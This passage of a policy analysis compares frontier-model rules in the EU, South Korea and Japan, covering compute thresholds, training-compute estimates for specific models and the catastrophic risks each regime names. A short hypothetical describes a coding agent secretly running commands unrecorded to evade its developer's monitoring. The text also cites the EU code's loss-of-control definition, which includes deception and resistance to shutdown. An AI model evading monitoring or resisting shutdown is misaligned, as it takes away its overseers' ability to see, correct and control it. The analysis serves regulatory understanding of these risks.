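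Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung gave the fullest explanation in a social media post after the Act took effect. According to ZDNet Korea, he wrote that the safety duty was a precaution against the sudden arrival of "superintelligence-level" AI, a level that even the leading global companies had not reached. He also wrote that no superintelligent AI with around 10^26 FLOP of cumulative computation existed.

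Ryu seems to have treated 10^26 FLOP as a sign of superintelligence, but the figure has no such meaning. If he meant that no model had used that much computation, he was wrong by Epoch's estimates. He may instead have meant that nobody had built a superintelligence. Few people would have disagreed, but the decree doesn't require one, and a system can apply state-of-the-art technology and threaten fundamental rights before it surpasses people at everything.

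The decree's second condition, that a model apply state-of-the-art technology, could help explain the gap. By January 2026 the ministry could have argued that Grok 3, and perhaps Grok 4, no longer met it. But some model is always the most advanced, so this condition could exclude every model in the world only in combination with the first, if all the models above the compute threshold had fallen behind and all the leading ones had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This can't be ruled out, because the leading developers mostly don't publish their training compute, but the ministry doesn't appear to have made this argument.

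The ministry would have a better defence under the third condition, because it could accept that a model was large and advanced but still conclude that the model raised no concern of broad and serious effects on fundamental rights. That conclusion would depend on the model's actual abilities and safeguards, so one would expect the ministry to cite tests or other evidence. Ryu instead tied the point to computation and superintelligence. Judging from the public record, officials most likely either relied on outdated figures or thought the duty was meant for future systems and paid little attention to the wording.

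There is no public sign that MSIT has since revised its view, though it has done some work on the rules. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that it planned a task force on improving the system from February 2026. By August it was consulting on the draft notice about Article 32 that BSA criticised. Amendments to the decree planned for July covered matters such as help for vulnerable groups and public procurement, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The three conditions still seem to apply, since a news agency report of 16 September, 윤's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026), describes them as current law.

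The ministry's position matters even during the grace period because companies are guided by it. As long as the ministry holds that the duties apply to nobody, a foreign developer has little reason to prepare the risk assessments that Article 32 requires.

### Japan

Japan has no compute threshold and no procedure for designating models.

Trade reports have suggested that this might change. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation Is Now Statutory*, a company blog post of April 2026, mentions reports of a future tier for frontier models in connection with a "high-impact" category, but says they have not been independently confirmed. The Act, the December 2025 guideline and the Basic Plan don't support these reports, since none of them creates a separate legal category of models. The blog post isn't a strong source in other respects either, since it presents the Basic Plan as having just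 come into operation, four months after the cabinet adopted it. Someone may also have confused Japan with South Korea, whose Act uses "high-impact" for AI in sensitive fields.

### How well compute predicts danger

ITIF wants Korea to drop compute as a criterion altogether. It argues that computation measures the resources that went into a model and is a poor guide to what happens when people use it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of computation, so a threshold that catches large language models might miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Fine-tuning can also change a model's impact at very little cost, and better chips and algorithms make any fixed threshold out of date.

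Faster chips make training operations cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a compute threshold, although a given model still takes the same number of operations to train. Better algorithms are a greater problem for safety because they let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. A model as dangerous as today's largest could eventually be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and later with less than 10^25.

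Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, has a similar effect. The small model picks up many of the larger one's abilities. Suppose a "teacher" with 300 billion active weights generates 1 trillion tokens of worked answers. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A "student" with 20 billion active weights then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including those answers, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold and less than a fiftieth of Korea's. The student stays well below both thresholds even when the computation that produced the synthetic data is counted, as the EU does, because most of the computation went into training the teacher, which this total excludes.

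Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer requests after training. Many models now do better on hard problems if they can reason at length before answering. If the hypothetical model with 100 billion active weights writes a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. This is negligible compared with its training compute, but the reasoning may let it solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do, depending on how well they use extra reasoning time.

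Korean companies have made a related complaint. One industry representative told ZDNet Korea that a model above 10^26 FLOP isn't necessarily dangerous to society and that the law needs another criterion as well. Another objected that nobody knows how the government will judge a model's risk, and warned that companies may lose the will to develop models without clear standards. These complaints conflict. The decree does contain other criteria, which make it less crude than a purely numerical rule but also leave companies unsure how it applies to them.

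The ministry replied that the figure is one tool for responding early to future risks, not an absolute criterion. Defenders of compute thresholds generally make a similar argument, that a threshold is a first filter that selects a few models for closer examination and spares the rest. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because a provider in the EU can rebut the presumption and a company in Korea can rely on the other two conditions.

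A compute threshold deals well with small dangerous models only if regulators have some way to bring in a model that it missed. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model, though the value of this power depends on the Commission noticing the model in time. Korea's ministry has no equivalent power and can't apply Article 32 to a model below 10^26 FLOP, whatever its capabilities. Min predicted that very few models would ever meet the Korean criteria because the threshold is ten times the EU's. Epoch's figures for Grok suggest that he underestimated how quickly training runs would grow, but his point still holds for efficient models, which may never reach the threshold.

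ITIF proposes replacing the compute threshold with evaluations of systems already in use. These would reveal problems that depend on how people use a system in a hospital or a bank, which a compute figure can't show. But they are a poor substitute for the threshold when the danger is catastrophic, because an evaluation after release comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a weapon or its weights are on thousands of computers. ITIF's proposal would work better as an addition, with regulators using compute to decide which models need examination before release and later tests to find the ones the threshold missed.

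### A bill to let the Korean state designate models

On 3 August 2026, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine other South Korean legislators introduced a bill to amend the AI Basic Act. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The sponsors say that high-performance models are already creating new threats of this kind, and they want a cyber-threat response system to protect critical infrastructure.

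They also say the present law contains only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate safety management for high-risk models. This overlooks Article 32, which is meant to provide such management. But their complaint is understandable because the ministry believes the article applies to no existing model.

The bill would bring Korea closer to the EU's approach, because the state could act on evidence of danger without waiting for a compute figure. It also refers to models, which would avoid much of the uncertainty that the word "system" causes in Article 32. National security and public safety relate more directly to a catastrophe than fundamental rights do. Much would depend on the details, especially who would supply the evidence for a designation and what a designated developer would have to do.

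Its prospects are uncertain. 안 reports that members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, on subjects ranging from AI agents to the labelling of edited images. By 7 August, seven had gone to the National Assembly's science and technology committee and the other two were still in the public notice period.

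## Whether European, Korean and Japanese models are covered

A government has the most influence over developers on its own territory, where it can deal directly with their offices, staff and data centres, so it matters whether each jurisdiction's frontier rules cover its own best models. In late 2026 the answer is probably yes for the EU, though by a small margin, and no for Korea and Japan.

### Mistral Large 4

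Europe's leading developer is Mistral, a company in Paris. It opened a public preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In its documentation, Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion weights, of which the model uses 52 billion for each token. The launch post by Mistral had given 49 billion. With the lower number, C = 6ND puts the EU threshold at

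10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 tokens

The model therefore crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion training tokens and Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP at about 340 trillion. With 52 billion active weights, the figures are 32 trillion and 320 trillion.

Mistral does not appear to have published a token count or a compute figure. Its launch post says only that the training data covered more than 160 languages. Thirty-four trillion tokens is a large but not unreasonable amount of text for a company of this size.

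The hardware allows a second estimate. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (Mistral's post says 3,800). Such a chip has a rated speed of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, it performs about 10^15:

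4,000 × 10^15 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is twice the EU threshold, but it would imply about 70 trillion tokens, which seems high. Models that use only some of their weights at a time often run less efficiently on the chips, and the two months may include interruptions or later stages of training. The total is just over 10^25 at 20 percent of the chips' rated speed, and about half the threshold at 10 percent. A fair range is 0.5 to 2 × 10^25, and I think the true figure is more likely than not above 10^25.

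Later training makes that somewhat more likely. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, which raised its coding and cyber defence scores, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission counts such training, which added about a third to the total if the company used all its chips at the same rate.

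Large 4 is almost certainly below the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that total in two months would have required each chip to sustain nearly twice its rated 16-bit speed.

The public does not know how Mistral's model is classified under the AI Act, though Mistral must have a rough idea. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* points out that the company's documents do not show the classification, and neither Mistral, which has signed the EU code, nor the Commission appears to have announced a notification.

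If Large 4's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, Mistral could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Its model card provides some evidence, since it ranks Chinese open-weight models above Large 4 on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mistral's marketing would make the case harder. In the launch post, Mistral calls Large 4 one of the world's most powerful models for cybersecurity and puts it among the top five on Artificial Analysis's cyber index. Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test in that index that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then fixing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task.

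The result is weak evidence about whether Large 4 is more skilled than those two models. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks would care about whether a model complies with malicious requests as well as how capable it is, especially when anyone can download it. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed that figure, and someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

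If the model turned out to be below 10^25, the Commission could still use the same evidence to support a designation. Without a designation, Large 4 would have only the duties of the lower tier. It might not get that tier's relief for open-source models because, as news.at explains, anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, was in a similar position. It has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion for each token, so it would have crossed 10^25 operations after training on about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, an older type with well under half the speed. At 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. It isn't possible to say whether Large 3 reached it without knowing the length of the run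 or the number of tokens.

### The Korean national models

South Korea's best-known models come from a government competition, the Proprietary AI Foundation Model project. MSIT supplies the teams with Nvidia chips and eliminates some teams at each stage, aiming to produce domestic models that can rival American and Chinese ones. Five teams started. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud and NC AI dropped out at the first evaluation in January, Naver amid allegations that it had relied on foreign technology. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later filled a vacant place.

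In August the ministry kept LG AI Research (K-EXAONE 2.0), SK Telecom (A.X K2) and Upstage (Solar Open2) and eliminated Motif (Motif 3), according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Motif objected, with some reason, since its model scored 47 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The ministry replied that benchmarks were only part of the assessment and promised a final decision within 15 days. It doesn't appear to have reinstated Motif.

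Among the first-round models, SK Telecom's A.X K1 had 519 billion weights, which the company called a Korean record. Upstage's model had about 100 billion, and Upstage planned to increase this to 200 billion and eventually 300 billion. Even if A.X K1 used every weight for every token, which would be unusual for a model that large, its training would reach 10^26 FLOP only after 32 trillion tokens.

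For the second-round models, the number of chips is a better guide to training compute. The government provided around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and planned about 1,000 for the second half. Press reports leave some doubt about whether these numbers are per team. The B200 is also a Blackwell chip, so 10^15 operations per second is again a reasonable speed. If the numbers are per team, each team's 768 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP running continuously for six months.

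No team could put all of that into one model, because it also needs chips for experiments and failed runs. If the final run took a third to a half of the time, the model would have used 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the Korean threshold. The companies may have added chips of their own, but a team would need about 6,400 in total to reach 10^26 FLOP in six months. With the 1,000 chips promised for the second half of the year, it would take more than three years.

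The teams also have little reason to make their models as large as possible. Before the August evaluation, 유 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'* that the teams expected agent skills, industrial use and commercial prospects to count for more, and were concentrating on finding real applications as well as improving their models. Motif's elimination suggests that they were right about the ministry's priorities.

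The ministry has some influence over the safety of these models even without Article 32. It controls the chips, and in August it praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But a good mark in the competition is a weak substitute for a legal duty, because it matters only while a company wants to stay in the project. Motif, which built the highest-scoring Korean model, is now outside the project.

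### Japanese models

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for two Japanese models. LLM-jp, an open research project based at the National Institute of Informatics, trained both on the same data. One has 8 billion weights and uses all of them for each token, while the other has 32 billion and uses about 3 billion per token. Each model processed about 10.5 trillion tokens in training, 6.3 trillion in a first phase and 4.2 trillion in a second with more mathematics and code.

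The formula gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10^23 for the 32-billion one. The smaller model took more than twice as much computation because more of its weights were active. Its total is still about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a two-hundredth of Korea's.

LLM-jp-4 is probably not the largest Japanese model, since companies such as SoftBank and Preferred Networks train their own. A larger model trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens would have to use about 160 billion weights per token to reach 10^25 floating-point operations, and 1.6 trillion to reach 10^26.

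Japan's AI Basic Plan aims for a trusted domestic frontier model, so the government hopes someone will build a much larger model than Japan has now. No Japanese rule for frontier models would apply to it, whatever its size.

### If the Korean and Japanese models were offered in Europe

Some of the Korean models may already be on the EU market, because offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market. 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the best of them ranks sixth worldwide among open-weight models.

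All of the models discussed here generate language. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* gives the AI Office's threshold for a general-purpose model as 10^23 FLOP, and even the smaller of the two LLM-jp-4 totals is about twice that. The models' developers would therefore probably have at least the lower tier's duties in the EU.

The Korean second-round models are less likely to fall in the upper tier, because they are probably below 10^25 and don't match the most advanced models. 이 puts the gap on the Artificial Analysis index at 16 points in August, down from 19 in January. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and the best Korean model scored 47. The Commission could still designate one of the Korean models on evidence of a particular danger.

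The next generation of Korean models could cross the EU's compute threshold. A team with 1,000 chips for six months would have up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP available, and would need to use about two thirds of it on one model to cross the threshold.

The figures in the table are estimates based on published model sizes and hardware, except for the LLM-jp-4 token counts. The EU column assumes that the developer offers the model in the EU.

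| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.5 to 2 × 10^25 | Probably upper tier; classification unpublished | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| Mistral Large 3 | Unknown; 10^25 if it used 41 trillion tokens | Uncertain | Very probably no frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open2, Motif 3 | Perhaps 4 to 6 × 10^24 each; up to 1.2 × 10^25 on state chips | Probably lower tier | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
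| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion weights | 5 × 10^23 | Lower tier | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| LLM-jp-4, 32 billion weights | 2 × 10^23 | Lower tier | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |

### Did Korea set its threshold to spare its own companies?

Korea may have chosen its threshold to protect domestic companies. Some American models exceed it and no Korean model comes near it, and the ministry that chose it also funds the Korean models. Protecting domestic companies would be consistent with the AI Basic Act, most of which is industrial policy.

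MSIT says it chose the 10^26 FLOP threshold to match the figure already in use in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that level, and California adopted the same number after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This history supports the ministry's explanation and shows that it didn't invent the figure to fit Korean companies.

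The ministry also didn't need a threshold as high as 10^26 to protect the models that existed when it drafted the decree in late 2025, since these were probably below 10^25 too. The difference matters more for later models. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, Korean teams would have had to start thinking about frontier duties around the time of the project's third round, whereas 10^26 gives them several more years unless they obtain far more chips. The ministry could have foreseen this because it was planning the chip supply.

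The ministry's treatment of foreign companies is harder to explain as protectionism. On the day the law took effect, officials announced that no model anywhere met the criteria. In doing so, they gave up the chance to burden foreign competitors with a threshold that covers xAI but not LG. The higher threshold also exempts foreign developers, including Mistral, whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

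Alignment with the American rules doesn't fully explain the decree, though. Its other two conditions, on state-of-the-art technology and fundamental rights, don't come from those rules, and they narrow the duties further. These choices suggest to me that the ministry wanted light regulation for everyone and used a respected foreign figure to support it. Sparing Korean companies was at least a welcome effect, but there is no direct evidence that it was the purpose.

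The ministry's two roles could conflict more seriously later. According to The Korea Times, in August it was reviewing plans to support frontier-level models, and it cited a trend towards treating AI models as strategic assets for national security. If those plans go ahead, the first Korean model above 10^26 may be one that the ministry paid for. It would then have to decide whether that model meets the other two conditions.

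## Which catastrophic risks the rules name

Several EU documents name dangers for developers of frontier models to look for, including biological weapons and loss of control. Korean law describes only harm to people, regardless of its cause. Japan relies mostly on general principles and an international code of conduct that contains a fairly detailed list of risks.

### Catastrophes and high-risk uses

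None of the three statutes defines catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 does, and its definition is useful for comparison. It covers a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Most EU and Korean rules on risky AI address harms other than catastrophic ones. A biased hiring tool can wrong thousands of applicants and a faulty diagnostic tool can kill patients, but the harm occurs case by case, and the organisation using the tool can usually stop using it once it notices the problem. These rules also depend on what the AI is for, and a general chatbot isn't sold to help people work with pathogens, even if someone asks it to.

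Korea's duties for high-impact AI apply to AI used within listed fields, which ECIPE says include energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities, as well as hiring and loan screening. They cover a power company's software for balancing the grid, but not a chatbot that an outsider uses to attack it. The final item in CSET's translation lets a decree add other fields that matter for life, physical safety and basic rights, but this would only extend the list of uses. In September 2026, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that the government was revising its guideline on recognising high-impact AI. Korean news about AI rules on "life and safety" often concerns these high-impact rules and has little to do with frontier models.

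### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the definitions. A systemic risk has three features:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
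3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products built on it.

The same article defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely disaster can still count.

The first feature is the most awkward for catastrophic risk. If only frontier models can guide a novice through making a virus today, but free models can do the same in two years, the danger will have grown but will no longer be specific to the frontier. Even so, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter want the duties to apply only to risks specific to the frontier, and they ask the Commission to make this clear in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. Under that reading, the developers of the free models might not have to assess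 the virus risk, but a frontier developer probably still would, because its newest model is likely to make the work easier than the free ones do.

The third feature fits a flaw that passes from one model into hundreds of products. It fits a single escaped agent less well, although a model that escapes once could presumably escape in other products too.

The binding articles do not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control as systemic risks. Article 55 requires cybersecurity, but this means protecting the model and the computers that hold it from intruders.

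The specific dangers appear in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. The recital begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified:

- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including easier access to weapons
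- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and harm to privacy
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

A recital can't create a duty, but it does make it much harder for a provider to argue that "systemic risk" in Article 55 excludes biological weapons.

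### The code's four specified risks

The EU code, which is voluntary, goes further by singling out four "specified systemic risks". It defines them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)** risks come from enabling attacks or accidents. They include making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain, or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control** means the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It may arise from a mismatch between the model's behaviour and human intentions or values, from deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking or resistance to changed goals, or from a model that builds other AI on its own.
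- **Cyber offence** means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation** means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three could plainly lead to a catastrophe. Manipulation is a more doubtful case. Deceiving a head of government during a military crisis could kill people, but distorting an election, though serious, doesn't kill anyone directly.

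Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to the environment and non-human welfare. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the code's five broad types of risk, but are not among its four specified risks.

### Life, safety and fundamental rights in Korea

Article 32 of the Korean Act requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks but doesn't list any. The decree's third condition for a system to fall under the article concerns the system's effects. BSA's version of the condition, which is fuller than Shin & Kim's summary, refers to broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. Some English summaries are misleading on this point. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* refers to the safety and rights "of users", which would exclude nearly everyone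 an engineered epidemic might kill. BSA's Korean text refers to people in general.

The ministry's draft safety notice uses similar terms. According to BSA, it defines risk as the likelihood that someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights will be infringed at any point in the AI's lifecycle, together with how severe the harm could be. A "safety incident" occurs when an AI failure "or the like" turns such a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety. Neither definition mentions weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

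BSA finds this too vague because the fundamental rights in Articles 10 to 37 of the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property. A developer could therefore struggle to tell a reportable incident from an ordinary wrong answer. BSA wants the notice to define both risk and incident by concrete and severe harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

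The ministry's guideline on advanced AI safety would be a convenient place to list dangers. It isn't binding, but the law firm Baker Botts says the ministry's guidelines are meant to shape how the Act works in practice.

Korean officials know about these dangers. A set of slides by Korea AISI (2025) lists loss of control, cyber intrusion and information on weapons of mass destruction among the risks of general-purpose AI, using categories from a British government publication. The institute's staff have also prepared a Korean guide to the EU code, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서* (최, 송 and colleagues), though it doesn't represent an official position. The institute's tasks under the Act include supporting work under Article 32, so it could supply the missing list, which the ministry could then put in the notice.

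Legislators have proposed more specific rules. The August bill on high-risk models mentions cyber threats to critical infrastructure. 안 also reports a 25 June bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues that would require businesses to limit an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the dangers of connecting it to outside systems. These requirements address part of the loss-of-control problem, though the bill doesn't use the term.

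The government has set up a superintelligence task force to identify ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. On 6 November 2026, the national AI strategy committee approved principles for future AI laws, including a quick response once a danger to life, physical safety or other basic rights materialises. Responding at that point is sensible for most harms but late for an epidemic.

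### Japan's principles and the Hiroshima list

Article 3 of Japan's AI Promotion Act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of improper use. The December 2025 guideline relies on general principles such as safety, fairness and transparency, and doesn't appear to list catastrophic risks.

Japan's communications and industry ministries jointly issue the AI Guidelines for Business, now in version 1.2, which apply to ordinary companies as well as frontier developers. Under their safety principle, businesses should avoid harm to life, health, property and the environment. Since the first version in 2024, the guidelines have also directed developers of advanced AI to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which names specific dangers.

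The G7 countries adopted that code in October 2023, when Japan held the presidency. Its first action asks developers to pay attention to:

- CBRN risks, including lower barriers to making or using weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- risks to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
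- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of law
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community

Much of Recital 110 repeats this list almost word for word, so EU law and Japanese guidance share a source for the catastrophic risks they name. The recital omits the Hiroshima code's remark that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and might belong in a system. It adds unintended problems of control, a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

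The second difference matters more. The Hiroshima list covers a model that copies its weights to an outside computer and runs there, since that is clearly self-replication, but it doesn't cover a model that stays where it is and resists being switched off. Such resistance clearly meets the EU code's definition of loss of control.

The Japanese AISI's guide to evaluating AI safety has ten headings, including fairness, privacy, robustness and the control of harmful output. The harmful output heading covers information related to terrorism and crime, so a tester could include questions about weapons under it. "Security" in the guide means protecting the AI system from attack. No heading deals with loss of control.

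| Text | Status | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks by means of AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, articles on systemic risk | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Act, Recital 110 | Guides interpretation | Named | Named | Named, as problems of control |
| EU code | Voluntary | Named | Named | Named and defined |
| Korean Act and decree | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
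| Korean notice, definitions of risk and incident | Draft | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Promotion Act | No penalties | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Hiroshima code | Voluntary | Named | Named | In part, as self-replication |

### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattack

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the scale, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

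This closely matches the EU code's description of cyber offence. It also fits the Act's general definition, since an attack on hospitals or power stations threatens public security and the capability is new even among frontier models. OpenAI's public version refuses advanced cyber requests, which lowers the risk, but the risk still belongs in the assessment because users may get around the refusals.

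Korea's wording can also cover Astra, if the model meets the other two conditions. An attack that shuts down hospitals endangers life, and mass theft of money or personal data infringes the constitutional rights to property and privacy. The draft notice's definition of an incident is less suitable, because when a criminal uses Astra to break into a power station, the model has worked as the criminal wanted, which is hard to call an AI failure. The words "or the like" probably allow the ministry to count such an attack as an incident, but the definition would be better if it mentioned misuse.

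For Japan, the relevant wording is in the Hiroshima code, which covers offensive cyber capabilities directly.

No law in the three jurisdictions gives legal effect to a "Critical" rating on a company's own scale. The rating is still useful evidence, because it would make it hard for OpenAI to argue to a regulator that a serious cyber risk from Astra was not reasonably foreseeable.

### A model that evades monitoring

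In a hypothetical case, a coding agent discovers that its developer is recording its commands. It finds a way to run some of them unrecorded and completes the task without damaging anything. The developer notices a week later.

Under the EU code, this is evidence of a loss-of-control risk. The definition refers to directing, modifying and shutting down a model. It doesn't mention monitoring, but people can't reliably direct an agent whose actions they can't see. The code also lists the ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk. Because the code covers risks, nobody needs to have suffered harm. If a provider hasn't signed the code, the Commission would have to argue from the general definition and the recital's reference to problems of control. That argument would be good, but the provider could reply that one harmless episode doesn't foreseeably affect the EU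 market.

The Korean case is weaker. The ministry could argue that evasion is a risk under the draft notice because it makes a later threat to life more likely. It isn't a safety incident, because no such threat became real and there was no serious harm to public safety. BSA's preferred wording would make even the first argument difficult. Yet a footnote in BSA's comments cites California's law, which counts some deception of this kind as a critical safety incident even without injury or damage. The law requires that the model deceived its developer to evade control or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

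The Hiroshima code would cover the agent by name only if it also copied itself or trained another model.

### Whether naming a risk matters

CSET explains that companies that have signed the EU code must always assess the four risks it specifies, whatever else they identify. They must also define measurable capability levels for each of the four, but may use different criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable. In a framework from November 2025, hosted by the AI testing organisation METR (2025), one developer focuses on the same four categories and also looks for others.

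When the rules are worded generally, the developer decides which risks to assess. It might decide after a short discussion that loss of control is far-fetched, and never test for it. A Korean official who disagreed would first have to show that the danger threatened life, safety or rights, and the best evidence would come from the test the developer didn't run. BSA identifies a related problem with the draft notice. If companies must report every risk that materialises, however minor, they have a reason to assess fewer risks.

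General wording has the advantage of covering a harm however the model causes it. It covers a mass poisoning whether the model designed the chemical, sabotaged a water plant or did something nobody has thought of. A list reflects what its drafters feared when they wrote it, and officials may need years to amend it. Developers may also concentrate on the listed dangers, since a regulator will ask about those first.

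These are good arguments against a closed list, but they are much weaker against the EU's approach, which combines a general definition with a short list of risks that signatories can't skip. The list probably matters least for weapons and cyberattacks, because any serious reading of "life" and "public safety" includes them. It matters most for loss of control, where the early signs may injure nobody and a developer that looks only for injuries could miss them.

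## What developers must do to manage the risks

After identifying a serious risk, a developer has to measure it, reduce it and decide whether to release the model. Suppose a company is preparing its first frontier model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and plans to sell access through an API in the EU, South Korea and Japan. In the EU, the model falls in the upper tier. In Korea, assume the ministry accepts that the model meets the decree's other two conditions, so Article 32 applies.

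### Article 55 of the AI Act

The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Article 55, which gives providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
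- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them
- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack

Article 55 doesn't set a minimum number of tests, require outside testers, or specify a level of risk at which a provider must hold a model back. The safety and security chapter of the EU code supplies these details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers that Article 55 covers. The rest of the EU procedure described here comes from that chapter, so it applies to companies that have signed it. Companies that haven't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

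### The framework

A signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework, its policy for managing systemic risk across all its models. In it, the company must explain when it will run checks during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of danger requires, and who is responsible. It must also forecast when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. If governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, it must describe how.

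According to the chapter text published by the Future of Life Institute, the company must give the framework final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If the company notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 October, it must approve the framework by 31 May and send it by 7 June. The AI Office can therefore read the company's criteria almost four months before release.

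The company can change the framework, but it has to record how and why. It must also review the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a near miss. The review covers whether the company has followed the framework.

### Finding and measuring the risks

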